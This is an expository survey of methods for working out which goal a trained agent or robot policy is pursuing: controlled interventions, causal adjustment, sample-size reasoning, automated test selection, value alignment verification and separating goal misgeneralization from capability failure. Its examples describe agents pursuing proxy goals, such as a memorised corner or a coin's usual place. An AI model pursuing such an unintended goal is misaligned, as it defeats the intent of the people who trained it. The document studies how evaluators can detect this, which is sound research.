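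Xing and colleagues found a robot version of the T-maze problem. They trained π₀, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, on one instruction with the camera at viewpoint A and another with the camera at viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first instruction. Someone designing a kitchen robot would be unlikely to think of "do whatever goes with this camera angle" as a goal, but it fitted the training data perfectly.

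Some coincidences are harder to spot. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, to examine an agent that played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. To their surprise, the displayed score was often as prominent on the maps as the player's character. The score rises as the game goes on, so an agent could use it to keep its place in a memorised route. In separate tests, they reset the displayed score now and then, randomised it, froze it and counted it down. Each edit changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early.

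The heat map had suggested a candidate that a person might never have listed, but it couldn't show whether that candidate was right, since it looked much the same under all four edits although the agent's performance differed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Pong, a simple tennis game. Earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues had shown that trained Pong agents judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. Yet heat maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using these maps to explore an agent's behaviour and running experiments to explain it. They surveyed 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on such maps and found more direct experimental evidence for only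 three.

They also recommend making each claim falsifiable by naming the feature, what the agent has learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. One claim in their survey was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that would refute this. Following this advice for a list of goals means writing down which way the agent should go in each planned maze under each goal, before running any of the mazes.

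### Checking what a change really changes

In the graph for the T-maze, arrows run from the pill and the floor to the agent's choice of arm. The trainers' rule for pairing pills with floors has arrows to both. The pill can therefore correlate with the choice either because the agent responds to the pill or because it responds to the floor paired with the pill. Placing the pill at random removes the arrow from the rule to the pill, so any remaining correlation comes from the agent's response to the pill.

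A graph also helps an evaluator notice when a change affects more than they intended. Atrey and colleagues call these "fat-hand" interventions, a term from the causal modelling literature. For example, teleporting the player alters its distance from everything on the screen at once.

Langosco and colleagues' test, in which a maze agent chose between a yellow gem and a red line, had a flaw of this kind. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) points out that the agent sees an image shrunk from 512 pixels wide to 64. The shrinking made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to whichever object it could see would have reached the gem more often, whether or not it preferred yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours so that the agent could always see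 them. Their first agent still preferred the gem, so the original finding held.

A change to the environment can also fail to take effect. The enemies in Amidar appear to follow fixed loops stored in a table, so an enemy that the evaluator moves jumps to the next position in its loop. Tosch, Clary and colleagues, who rebuilt three Atari games for *Toybox* (2019) so that researchers could edit them, had to replace the movement rule itself. They also ran into a test that no agent could pass. In their version of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, they varied the launch angle in steps of 5 degrees. A ball launched horizontally bounces from side to side forever and never reaches a brick, so a score of zero at that angle is not evidence about the agent.

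### Kinds of change

| Change | Goals it can separate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target | The object, or its usual place | After a short move, both goals may still call for the same action |
| Remove the target | Responding to the object, or repeating a habit | An agent may act on the assumption that the object is still there |
| Recolour the target | Its colour, or its other features | The new colour may be harder to see |
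| Duplicate the target | Any such object, or the one in the usual place | The agent may take the nearer copy |
| Force a choice between two objects | Two features that always occurred together | The agent may touch one object on its way to the other |
| Block a route | A destination, or a memorised path to it | The agent may not know how to make a detour |
| Freeze or alter something else | The target, or a cue that accompanied it | The change may make the task harder |

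How far an evaluator moves a target can change what they conclude. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested π₀.₅, another robot policy that takes written instructions, in a simulated scene where the robot had to fetch alphabet soup. In ten runs at each place, the robot reached the soup 90 to 100% of the time at three nearby new places and never at three places farther away. An evaluator who tried only the short moves would have concluded that the policy goes to the soup wherever the soup is. At one of the nearby places, the robot reached the soup every time but completed the task in only 30% of runs, so evaluators should record where an agent goes as well as whether it succeeds.

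Removing the target gives weaker evidence than moving it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) took away a bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up, and the robot still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. Its goal could be the spot, but a robot that wanted the dressing and had learned that it is always there might do the same. If the robot still reached for that spot when the dressing was in plain view somewhere else, the second explanation would be much less plausible.

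Removing other objects can be more informative. Researchers had often claimed that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout, so that the ball gets behind the wall and clears many quickly. Tosch and colleagues gave an agent boards on which a single brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel, and repeated this for every brick. An agent aiming for tunnels should have hit the last brick about as quickly on the left as on the right. Theirs cleared one central column very quickly and took much longer over most others, and it sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. They also removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would shelter under the remaining one, but it kept to its usual positions.

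Duplicating a target is a poor way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right end of the corridor. If there are coins at both ends and an agent after coins picks either one with equal probability, it takes two steps right with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. An agent after the right end does so with probability 0.81. Seeing two steps right therefore shifts the odds by only about 2 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 when the evaluator moves the only coin to the left. Duplication is more useful for finding out how specific a goal is, such as whether the agent will accept any coin.

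Blocking a route works best when the agent has an alternative it knows how to use. In Amidar, the player can escape enemies by jumping past them. When Tosch and colleagues started the enemies close to the player, the agent coped better than they expected because it was using up its jumps. Without jumps, it died quickly whenever the enemies moved by a rule that wasn't used in training. The researchers concluded that agents had largely memorised paths that were safe under the training rule, and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies.

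Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong tests whether an agent relies on the ball or the paddle. Blüml and colleagues did this by overwriting the game's memory so that the opponent stood still whenever the ball was heading for the agent. This makes the game no harder, but agents that rely on the paddle play worse. The team prefers simplifications because a drop in score on a harder game could be due to the difficulty alone. To check that their changes were simplifications, they tested more than 120 people, each on one game and one altered version of it. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

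### Matched runs and a fair baseline

Replaying an episode with the same seed keeps chance out of the comparison. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory, because these agents may remember the earlier ones. Starting a fresh episode for each change avoids this problem.

A forced choice also needs a baseline, because an agent can run into one object while heading for the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by pairing a yellow line with an invisible object. Agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time is the strongest preference the test can show in these mazes. Interpreting that result on a scale from 50% for no preference to 100% for complete preference would understate it.

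With that baseline, they tested 100 agents that differed only in the random seed used in training, each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as they would if their goal were "yellow things". But when the line was green, many agents preferred it to the gem. A goal of "yellow things" can't explain that change, since neither line is yellow.

The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive colour. The network receives a screen image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks just like the line it trained on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training new agents on plain black backgrounds. An agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted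 for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line. They had expected a closer fit and suspect that another factor is involved. Testing one more colour was enough to show that "yellow things", a reasonable conclusion from the first test, was too simple a description of what the agents were pursuing.

### Working out the effect

For the T-maze test, Déletang and colleagues drew a maze from the two kinds that A knew, then randomly chose whether to move the pill to the other side. They found that A went left with probability 0.536 when the pill was on the left, and right with probability 0.473 when it was on the right.

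The sum that the first section gave for interventions is called the adjustment formula, and we can use it to work back from these two averages to what A did on each floor. On the floor that matches a left-hand pill, A goes left with probability 0.996. If the two floors were exactly equally common, A would have to go left about 8% of the time on the other floor, since 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.076 = 0.536. But the same sum for right-hand pills fails. A goes right with probability 0.987 on the matching floor, and half of that is already more than 0.473. The floors must have come out slightly uneven in the sample. Shares of 53% and 47% fit both figures if A goes to the pill in only 1.7% of the mazes where the floor points the other way:

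left-hand pill: 0.53 × 0.996 + 0.47 × 0.017 = 0.536

right-hand pill: 0.47 × 0.987 + 0.53 × 0.017 = 0.473.

An agent that tossed a coin would also average about one half, so the analysts needed the test in which they set the floor as well.

When an evaluator randomises the pill properly, the share of left turns among runs with a left-hand pill estimates the same quantity as the formula. The formula matters when the runs are unbalanced. If 80% of the runs with a left-hand pill used the matching floor, A would go left in about 80% of all left-pill runs, and a careless evaluator might conclude that it mostly follows the pill. Weighting the two floors equally lowers the figure to about 51%.

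### Failures that an average hides

In their pick-up study, Déletang and colleagues trained two agents in a square room containing a reward. The reward could be anywhere in the room for the first agent, but was always in the southern quarter for the second. When tested with southern rewards, the agents succeeded with probability 0.988 and 0.965 respectively. When the researchers moved the reward, the first agent did equally well everywhere, while the second succeeded with probability 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north.

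The team attributes this decline to distance from the southern quarter. Distance fits the result in the north, but it can't easily explain the 20-point gap between east and west, which is larger than chance would produce if each quarter had about 250 runs. A finer grid of reward positions might reveal the cause. The study also leaves open whether the agent was looking for something else in the north or didn't know how to get there, which would take a different kind of test to determine.

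In the floor-memory study, the analysts intervened in the middle of an episode. A tile at the start of a wide corridor in a T-shaped maze shows which end of the T holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. One agent had an internal memory and the other did not, but both turned the correct way in more than 97% of ordinary runs. The analysts suspected that the agent without memory moved to one wall when it saw the cue and then followed that wall. To test this, they pushed each agent across to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory went back and chose correctly with probability 0.996 for either cue. The agent without memory chose correctly with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

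These low figures are better evidence than a fall to one half, because an agent that had merely lost track would still guess right about half the time. An agent that is wrong in nearly every run must still be following something, probably the wall, since that is what the push changed.

The key-door study concerns a subgoal, fetching the key to a door that sometimes blocks the way to a reward. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A with open and closed doors and agent B with closed doors only. A got the reward with probability 0.977 and B with probability 0.991. When the analysts closed the door, each agent took the key with probability 0.998. When they opened it, A took the key with probability 0.513, while B still took it with probability 0.996. Because B takes the key even when it doesn't need it, "fetch the key, then the reward" predicts its behaviour better than "get the reward by the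 shortest route". A isn't perfectly efficient either, since it took an unnecessary key about half the time.

To measure how much the door influences the reward by way of the key, the analysts also set whether the agent had the key. A got the reward with probability 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it, averaged over open and closed doors. They then chained the two steps:

door closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978

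door open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744.

The difference, 0.2338 before rounding, is the effect along the path from door to key to reward. For B it is 0.0014, because the door makes almost no difference to whether B takes the key. A gets the reward in 99.5% of runs with an open door, so its figure doesn't mean that it fails in a quarter of them. The calculation averages the key's value over both kinds of door, although a key is worth nothing when the door is already open. This makes it a sound way to detect that A responds to the door, but a poor guide to how much reward depends on it.

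### When nobody can rerun the episode

All these tests need a simulator, or at least repeated access to the agent. The gated-room study is about what an analyst can conclude from a single recording. Two rooms each hold a red pill and a green pill. One of the two gates opens at random, and the agent goes in and takes a red pill. The analyst tries to infer which pill the agent would have taken if the other gate had opened.

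With a simulator, the analyst could rewind the episode and open the other gate. Without one, Déletang and colleagues trained two reference agents, one rewarded for red pills and one for green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Seeing the agent take one red pill raises the probability that it is the red type to 0.996. A red-type agent takes red behind either gate with about the same probability, so the probability that the agent would have taken red behind the other gate is 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

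That answer is very confident for a single observation, mostly because the analyst assumes that only two types of agent exist. If the population had included agents that take whichever pill is nearer, the analyst could have inferred much less from one red pill. The team acknowledges that without a suitable reference population, an analyst can't make a meaningful claim about what the agent would have done. No one could check the claim either, because no one can rerun the episode.

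### How many runs

For a proportion p from n independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.536 and n = 1,000, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. If only half of the 1,000 runs had a left-hand pill, it is about 4.4 points. Déletang and colleagues report the number of runs but give no confidence intervals, and warn that small samples could lead an analyst to underestimate the chance of failure.

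The team starts from a flat prior, which with two outcomes amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. An agent that succeeded in all of 250 runs would then score 251/252, or 0.996. The team's many values of 0.996 therefore probably reflect perfect records in about a quarter of the 1,000 runs, rather than agents that fail once in 250. A perfect record in 250 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%.

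The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. Ten runs would have been enough to tell A from B, because an agent that succeeds with probability 0.996 gets ten out of ten 96% of the time, while one with probability 0.536 does so only 0.2% of the time. Ruling out rare behaviour takes far more runs. For example, the robot that never reached the soup in ten attempts at a distant place could still have a true success rate of 26%.

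One result of a single run can also be more informative than another. In the mimic study, a red agent and a blue agent simultaneously step left or right. One moves at random and the other copies it, apart from occasional random actions. An observer can't tell which is the leader by watching. The analysts forced the red agent to step left. If blue then went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.823, because a follower would rarely do that. If blue went left, the probability fell only to 0.361, because a leader would go left half the time anyway. If blue matched red in ten such runs in a row, the odds would be about 300 to 1 that blue is the follower, so an evaluator who keeps getting the less informative result should repeat the test.

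A conclusion about one trained agent may not hold for another produced by the same code, and running the first agent more times doesn't solve this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### The labour of finding hypotheses

Déletang and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. They spotted the floor in the T-maze by eye and don't expect that to work in general. The work takes ingenuity and a lot of time, and they didn't know how to scale it up by automating it. Their studies give little idea of how often an analyst would succeed, because the same team designed the mazes and the quirks that the analysts then found. Later researchers have automated part of the job, mostly choosing among environments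 once somebody has listed the goals.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research should make this kind of testing routine. They want researchers to observe, perturb and interpret AI agents' behaviour, as scientists do with animals and people, instead of recording only whether the agents succeed. They call for benchmarks that let an evaluator change one detail of an environment and measure the effect. They focus mainly on agents built on language models but also cite earlier examples from robotics. In one, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional controllers on standard tasks, though such behaviour could damage a real machine.

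They also offer a definition. Let M be an ordinary success score and φ a property of the policy that an evaluator cares about. M fails to identify φ if two policies have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test B is a measurement of the agent's behaviour that differs whenever φ differs:

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

In the T-maze, M is the success rate in ordinary mazes, φ is whether the pill guides the agent, and B is how often the agent goes to a pill that the evaluator has placed at random. The two agents have nearly the same M but clearly differ in B.

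The definition is useful mainly because it requires the evaluator to specify φ. One test is enough if φ is "whether the pill guides the agent", but not if φ is "what guides the agent". Suppose the walls had also changed colour with the pill's side during training. An agent that followed the walls would score about one half on the pill test, just as A did, and the evaluator couldn't tell the two agents apart without first thinking of the walls. Cherep and colleagues call for future work on automated tools that infer an agent's strategy from its actions, which might eventually suggest such candidates.

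## Choosing the most informative test environments automatically

Once an evaluator has a list of candidate goals, they can largely automate the choice of test layout. The computer needs a prediction of how an agent with each goal would behave in every layout the evaluator could build, and a rule for ranking the layouts. A standard rule from Bayesian statistics is to choose the layout with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the evaluator expects the test to reduce their uncertainty about the agent's goal.

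### Expected information gain

Let P(g) be the probability that the evaluator currently gives to goal g, and P(o | g, e) the probability of behaviour o in layout e if the agent is pursuing g. The evaluator's uncertainty is the entropy of P(g):

H = −Σ_g P(g) log₂ P(g).

This is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 0 when the evaluator is certain. Seeing behaviour o changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule and leaves a new entropy, H(o, e). The evaluator doesn't know in advance which behaviour will occur, so the formula averages over all of them:

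EIG(e) = H − Σ_o P(o | e) · H(o, e), with P(o | e) = Σ_g P(g) P(o | g, e).

The result is the mutual information between the goal and the behaviour. Xing and colleagues used a normalised form of this quantity to measure how much two features overlap in training data.

In the same five-cell corridor, with the same agent, the evaluator gives even odds to the goals "coin" and "right end". The evaluator can put a coin in cell 5, in cell 1, or in both.

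| Layout | Probability of two steps right | Probability of two steps left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 5 | "Coin" 0.81, "right end" 0.81 | "Coin" 0.01, "right end" 0.01 | 0 bits |
| Coin in cell 1 | "Coin" 0.01, "right end" 0.81 | "Coin" 0.81, "right end" 0.01 | 0.74 bits |
| Coins in both | "Coin" 0.41, "right end" 0.81 | "Coin" 0.41, "right end" 0.01 | 0.22 bits |

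With the coin in cell 1, the evaluator has a 41% chance of seeing two steps right and a 41% chance of seeing two steps left. Either result makes one goal 98.8% likely and leaves an entropy of 0.095 bits. The other 18% of the time, the agent takes one step each way and the entropy stays at 1 bit. The expected entropy is therefore 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits, so the expected gain is 0.74 bits.

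The layout with two coins is more useful than it first appears, because two steps left favour "coin" by 41 to 1 and the evaluator can expect to see them in about a fifth of runs. Two steps right favour "right end" by only about 2 to 1.

If the agent stepped towards its goal with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the gain from putting the coin in cell 1 would fall from 0.74 to 0.06 bits. A realistic maze has far too many possible runs to add up, so an evaluator would have to estimate the probabilities by simulating an agent for each goal in each layout.

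### Making routes separate early

Researchers in automated planning have studied a version of this problem that doesn't use probabilities. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) start with a model of an environment and a set of possible goals, then look for changes to the environment that make any agent reveal its goal as early as possible. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear.

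Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of an open grid and can't move diagonally. Its two possible goals are both four rows up, one of them a column to the left and the other a column to the right. The agent can go straight up for four steps without revealing which goal it is pursuing, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If a wall blocks the square directly above the start, the agent has to begin by stepping left or right, which lowers the measure to 0 without making either route longer. *Goal Recognition Design* gives a method for finding which actions to remove from an environment to minimize this measure, and the method was effective in the paper's experiments.

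A tutorial by Keren and Yeoh (2019), also called *Goal Recognition Design*, lists the assumptions of the basic setting: agents are optimal, actions always have the same result, and everyone can see everything. Other papers relax some of these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the approach to agents that don't take the best path. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) deal with actions that have random results in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, and point out that an earlier definition of the measure for such problems didn't match its intuitive meaning.

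A worst-case measure can undervalue a test. In the corridor with coins at both ends, an agent that wants coins might go right, taking the same route as an agent that wants the right end. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 2 steps, the same as with a single coin in cell 5, even though the two-coin layout has some expected information gain and the single-coin layout has none.

Early recognition matters most when someone has to respond while the agent is still acting, as in the airport example in Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019). An evaluator with a simulator can watch the whole run and repeat it, so whether the routes separate at all matters more than how early they do.

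### Finding where the current guess does worst

Goal recognition design needs a list of goals. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability distribution over whole reward functions and use it to choose where to watch an expert next. Their criterion is regret, the reward that a policy loses by not being optimal. They choose the environment T that solves

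max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

V(π, R, T) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π in environment T if the true reward function is R, and V*(R, T) is the highest value any policy can achieve there. A policy's loss is V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T). The algorithm samples reward functions from the current distribution and, for each environment, looks for the policy with the smallest average loss across the samples. It then chooses the environment where this smallest average loss is largest. After observing the expert there, it updates the distribution and repeats the process.

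In the corridor, this rule selects the layout with the coin in cell 1, because any policy there does badly under one of the two goals. The other two layouts have zero regret. With coins at both ends, a policy that goes right reaches both a coin and the right end, so it loses nothing under either goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect performance, because an expert's time is expensive. An evaluator who wants to identify the goal might disagree. The two-coin layout would still be worth running if it were the only one they could build.

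The team tested the method in a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, where the algorithm could add, remove or move obstacles. It was given two expert runs in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and every strip of lava. Watching the expert in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Adding obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three, and sometimes produced a maze that the expert couldn't solve.

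This is good evidence that the method beats random layouts when each demonstration is costly, but the results for larger problems are mixed. For these, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the full distribution with a handful of separate reward estimates. They used the final estimate to train new agents in unfamiliar environments, and scored the agents on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the expert:

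| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing environments carefully was no better than choosing them at random, and most of the benefit came from having several environments. An evaluator who can easily run thousands of simulations of a frozen policy may therefore gain less from careful selection than someone who has to pay for each demonstration.

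Like the identifiability theorems, the method also assumes a soft-optimal expert in every environment, which a frozen policy may not be.

### Training an agent to run the experiments

Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a second agent to do the experimenting. This probing agent shares an environment with a target agent and can interfere while the target works, for example by moving a piece of wall. One network compresses the target's moves so far into a short list of numbers, m_t, and another uses the list to predict the target's next move. Both learn from their prediction errors. At each step, the probing agent receives the reward

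r_t = ‖m_t − m_(t−1)‖².

The probing agent therefore learns to interfere in ways that change the target's behaviour as much as possible. The network that produces m_t stays fixed while the probing agent is updated, so that the reward reflects changes in the target and not in the network.

They trained the system on four tasks with little or no variation in layout, then tested whether the learned model of the target could do the target's task in new settings. In one task, the target had to find a gap in a wall and get to the other side of a room. The model succeeded in 71% of new rooms, while a model trained with random probing succeeded in 13% and one trained only by watching the target succeeded in 11%. In a harder maze with keys, hammers and doors, the model succeeded 36% of the time and the alternatives never succeeded. In a number-sorting task, random probing did almost as well as learned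 probing, with success rates of 80% and 82% respectively.

The targets in these experiments were hand-written programs that searched for the best plan or followed a sorting procedure. The team also assumes that a target always reveals its intentions truthfully. If a trained network got stuck when a wall moved, the probing agent would see plenty of new behaviour, but much of it might reflect confusion rather than the network's goal.

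A bigger problem for an evaluator is that a change in behaviour may reveal nothing about the goal. Suppose the coin is in cell 5 and the probing agent blocks cell 4. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the right end would both have to stop, so the probing agent would earn its reward without helping the evaluator tell them apart. Shu and colleagues found that their probing agents became obstructive. In the maze, one learned to place doors so that the target had to go back and forth for tools. An evaluator could instead reward the probing agent for expected information gain about the goal, but this would again require a list of candidate goals.

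Cherep and colleagues' 2026 system automatically creates test environments for agents that use the web. It intercepts web pages and produces altered versions, so that researchers can attribute an agent's choices to the details they changed. When the team varied details such as prices, ratings and nudges on a shopping site, the agents were far more sensitive to all of them than human users were. This is a useful check that the alterations affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system can recover a goal the researchers already know. As described, the system also doesn't decide which variants would be most informative.

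### A short test for the intended goal

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether an agent has the intended goal, not which goal it has. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that works for any agent and that an agent with the wrong values should fail. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected total reward under the tester's reward function is within ε of the best possible.

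To build a test, the tester writes the reward as a weighted sum of features that the tester and the agent share. In each state, the tester compares the best action under their own reward with each worse one, and calculates how much of each feature the agent would collect after either action. Each comparison gives an inequality that the agent's weights should satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester uses linear programming to remove the redundant ones and builds the test from the rest.

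The corridor shows how short such a test can be. Suppose the tester wants only the coin, which can be at either end, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let w₁ be the agent's weight on "is at the coin" and w₂ its weight on "is in cell 5". The most demanding question puts the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 1. If the agent leaves at once, it reaches the coin after four steps. If it waits one step first, it gains γw₂ for the extra step in cell 5 but loses γ⁴w₁ by reaching the coin a step later. Leaving at once is therefore better only if w₂ < γ³w₁ = 0.729w₁.

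The tester needs only one other inequality, w₁ + w₂ > 0, which comes from putting the coin in cell 5. So two questions cover all ten combinations of agent and coin positions. An agent that wants only the right end passes with the coin in cell 5 but fails with the coin in cell 1. An agent that wants the wall beside cell 5 would fail too, even though nobody listed the wall as a possible goal.

The guarantee requires a rational agent that can, for example, report its rewards or rank pairs of routes. A frozen policy that outputs only moves gives the tester less information. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify such a policy with certainty, because a policy that acts at random might choose correctly every time. An agent that picks between two moves at random would pass a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts.

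For these policies, they compared three ways of choosing the states in which to watch the agent act. States along especially informative routes gave the most accurate tests in random grid worlds. Tests using states taken directly from the remaining inequalities needed fewer questions but let more misaligned agents pass. Choosing every state where the best action was much better than average produced many redundant questions.

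They also tried a driving simulation in which the agent ranked pairs of routes. They first collected preferences from a simulated human, and one six-question test classified every agent correctly. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

A tester with complete control over the environment needs only two test environments, however many states there are. In both, the agent can either stay in its current state or take a gamble between the tester's best and worst states. Suppose the tester values a state at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and allows an error of 0.05. The agent should stay in the environment where the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and gamble in the one where the chance is 65%. An agent that values the state at 0.8 would stay both times and fail. Each environment includes a gamble like this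 for every state, so the tester needs to see the agent's whole policy in both. Amin and Singh's procedure took 13 experiments for five states because it had to find each value, whereas this test only has to check values the tester already knows.

Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. If the features left out floor colour, a test might use only floors on which an agent that follows colour happens to make the right moves. The two-environment test doesn't need shared features, but it relies on the agent understanding a gamble it has never seen.

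### Searching for failures of any kind

Other automatic methods search for situations in which an agent fails, whatever the reason. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated car that sometimes hit walls and a simulated humanoid that sometimes fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the team used to train the humanoid.

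Failures this rare give a search little to learn from. The team therefore trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, using records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed much more often. The algorithm draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

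The same predictor can help estimate how often an agent fails. The evaluator tests risky starting conditions more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The savings depend on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough otherwise.

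A failure found this way gives the evaluator an episode to study, but it doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. A driving agent that hits a wall on a bend may prioritize speed over avoiding a crash, or it may have misjudged the bend. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator would need a different test, such as a bend where slowing down is easy but adds time.

Such a search can also miss a wrong goal. Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions only from the training distribution. In the training mazes, the mouse that heads for the upper right corner gets the cheese as reliably as one that wants cheese, so searching those mazes could find some where the mouse gets lost but none that reveal its goal. If the evaluator lets the cheese's position vary between mazes, a few random mazes should be enough to reveal the goal.

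## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

When an agent misses its target in an unfamiliar environment, it may be pursuing a different goal, or it may not know how to reach the target. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In the pick-up room, an agent that had only found rewards in the south usually missed rewards in the north, and either explanation would fit.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, in which it stops doing anything sensible in the changed environment. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable agent can only cause accidents.

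They also give two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. The training environments must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, since otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of actions. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

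### What to measure

A wrong goal and a lost skill both lead to a low score on the intended goal. To tell them apart, an evaluator also has to measure how often the agent reaches the proxy target, how well it handles the rest of the task, and how often an agent indifferent to the intended target would reach it by accident.

| Reaches the intended target | Reaches the proxy target | Handles the rest of the task | Most likely explanation |
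|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | Only in passing | Well | The intended goal |
| About as often as by accident | Almost always | Well | Goal misgeneralization |
| Rarely | Rarely | Badly | Capability failure |
| About as often as by accident | Rarely | Well | A goal that isn't on the list |

The conclusion can depend heavily on how often an agent would reach the coin by accident. Suppose a CoinRun policy that can't see the coin would still run into it on 40% of levels, and the agent under test collects it on 55%. If the agent goes for the coin on a share s of levels and always gets it, and ignores it on the rest, then s + (1 − s) × 0.40 = 0.55, so s = 0.25 and the agent goes for the coin on only a quarter of levels.

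The baseline policy needs to be skilled. An agent that pressed buttons at random would usually die early in a level and rarely touch a coin further on, so almost any competent agent would seem to be pursuing the coin by comparison.

Reaching the proxy target shows that an agent has kept some skills, but the intended target may require others. A mouse that has only travelled to the upper right corner may never have learned to find its way to the lower left. The most informative mazes are therefore those with the cheese a step or two from the mouse's usual route. If the mouse walks past it, poor navigation is no longer a plausible explanation, though the mouse might still fail to recognise cheese in an unusual place.

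### CoinRun with a moved coin

CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically so that agents have to learn general skills. The agent earns 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran there when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place it could reach.

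To see how much variety in training would prevent this, they trained a series of agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and went to the end. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training, so that figure doesn't include any skill lost because the coin had moved. But an agent that gets to the end of a test level has clearly kept most of its skills.

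Langosco and colleagues used as their baseline a policy that treats the coin as invisible and collects it only by running into it. Without this baseline, nobody could have told accidental successes from deliberate ones. Even the agent that had never seen a coin away from the end missed the moved coin less often than the baseline did. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on the agent, so their statement elsewhere that it "ignores the coin completely" is a little too strong.

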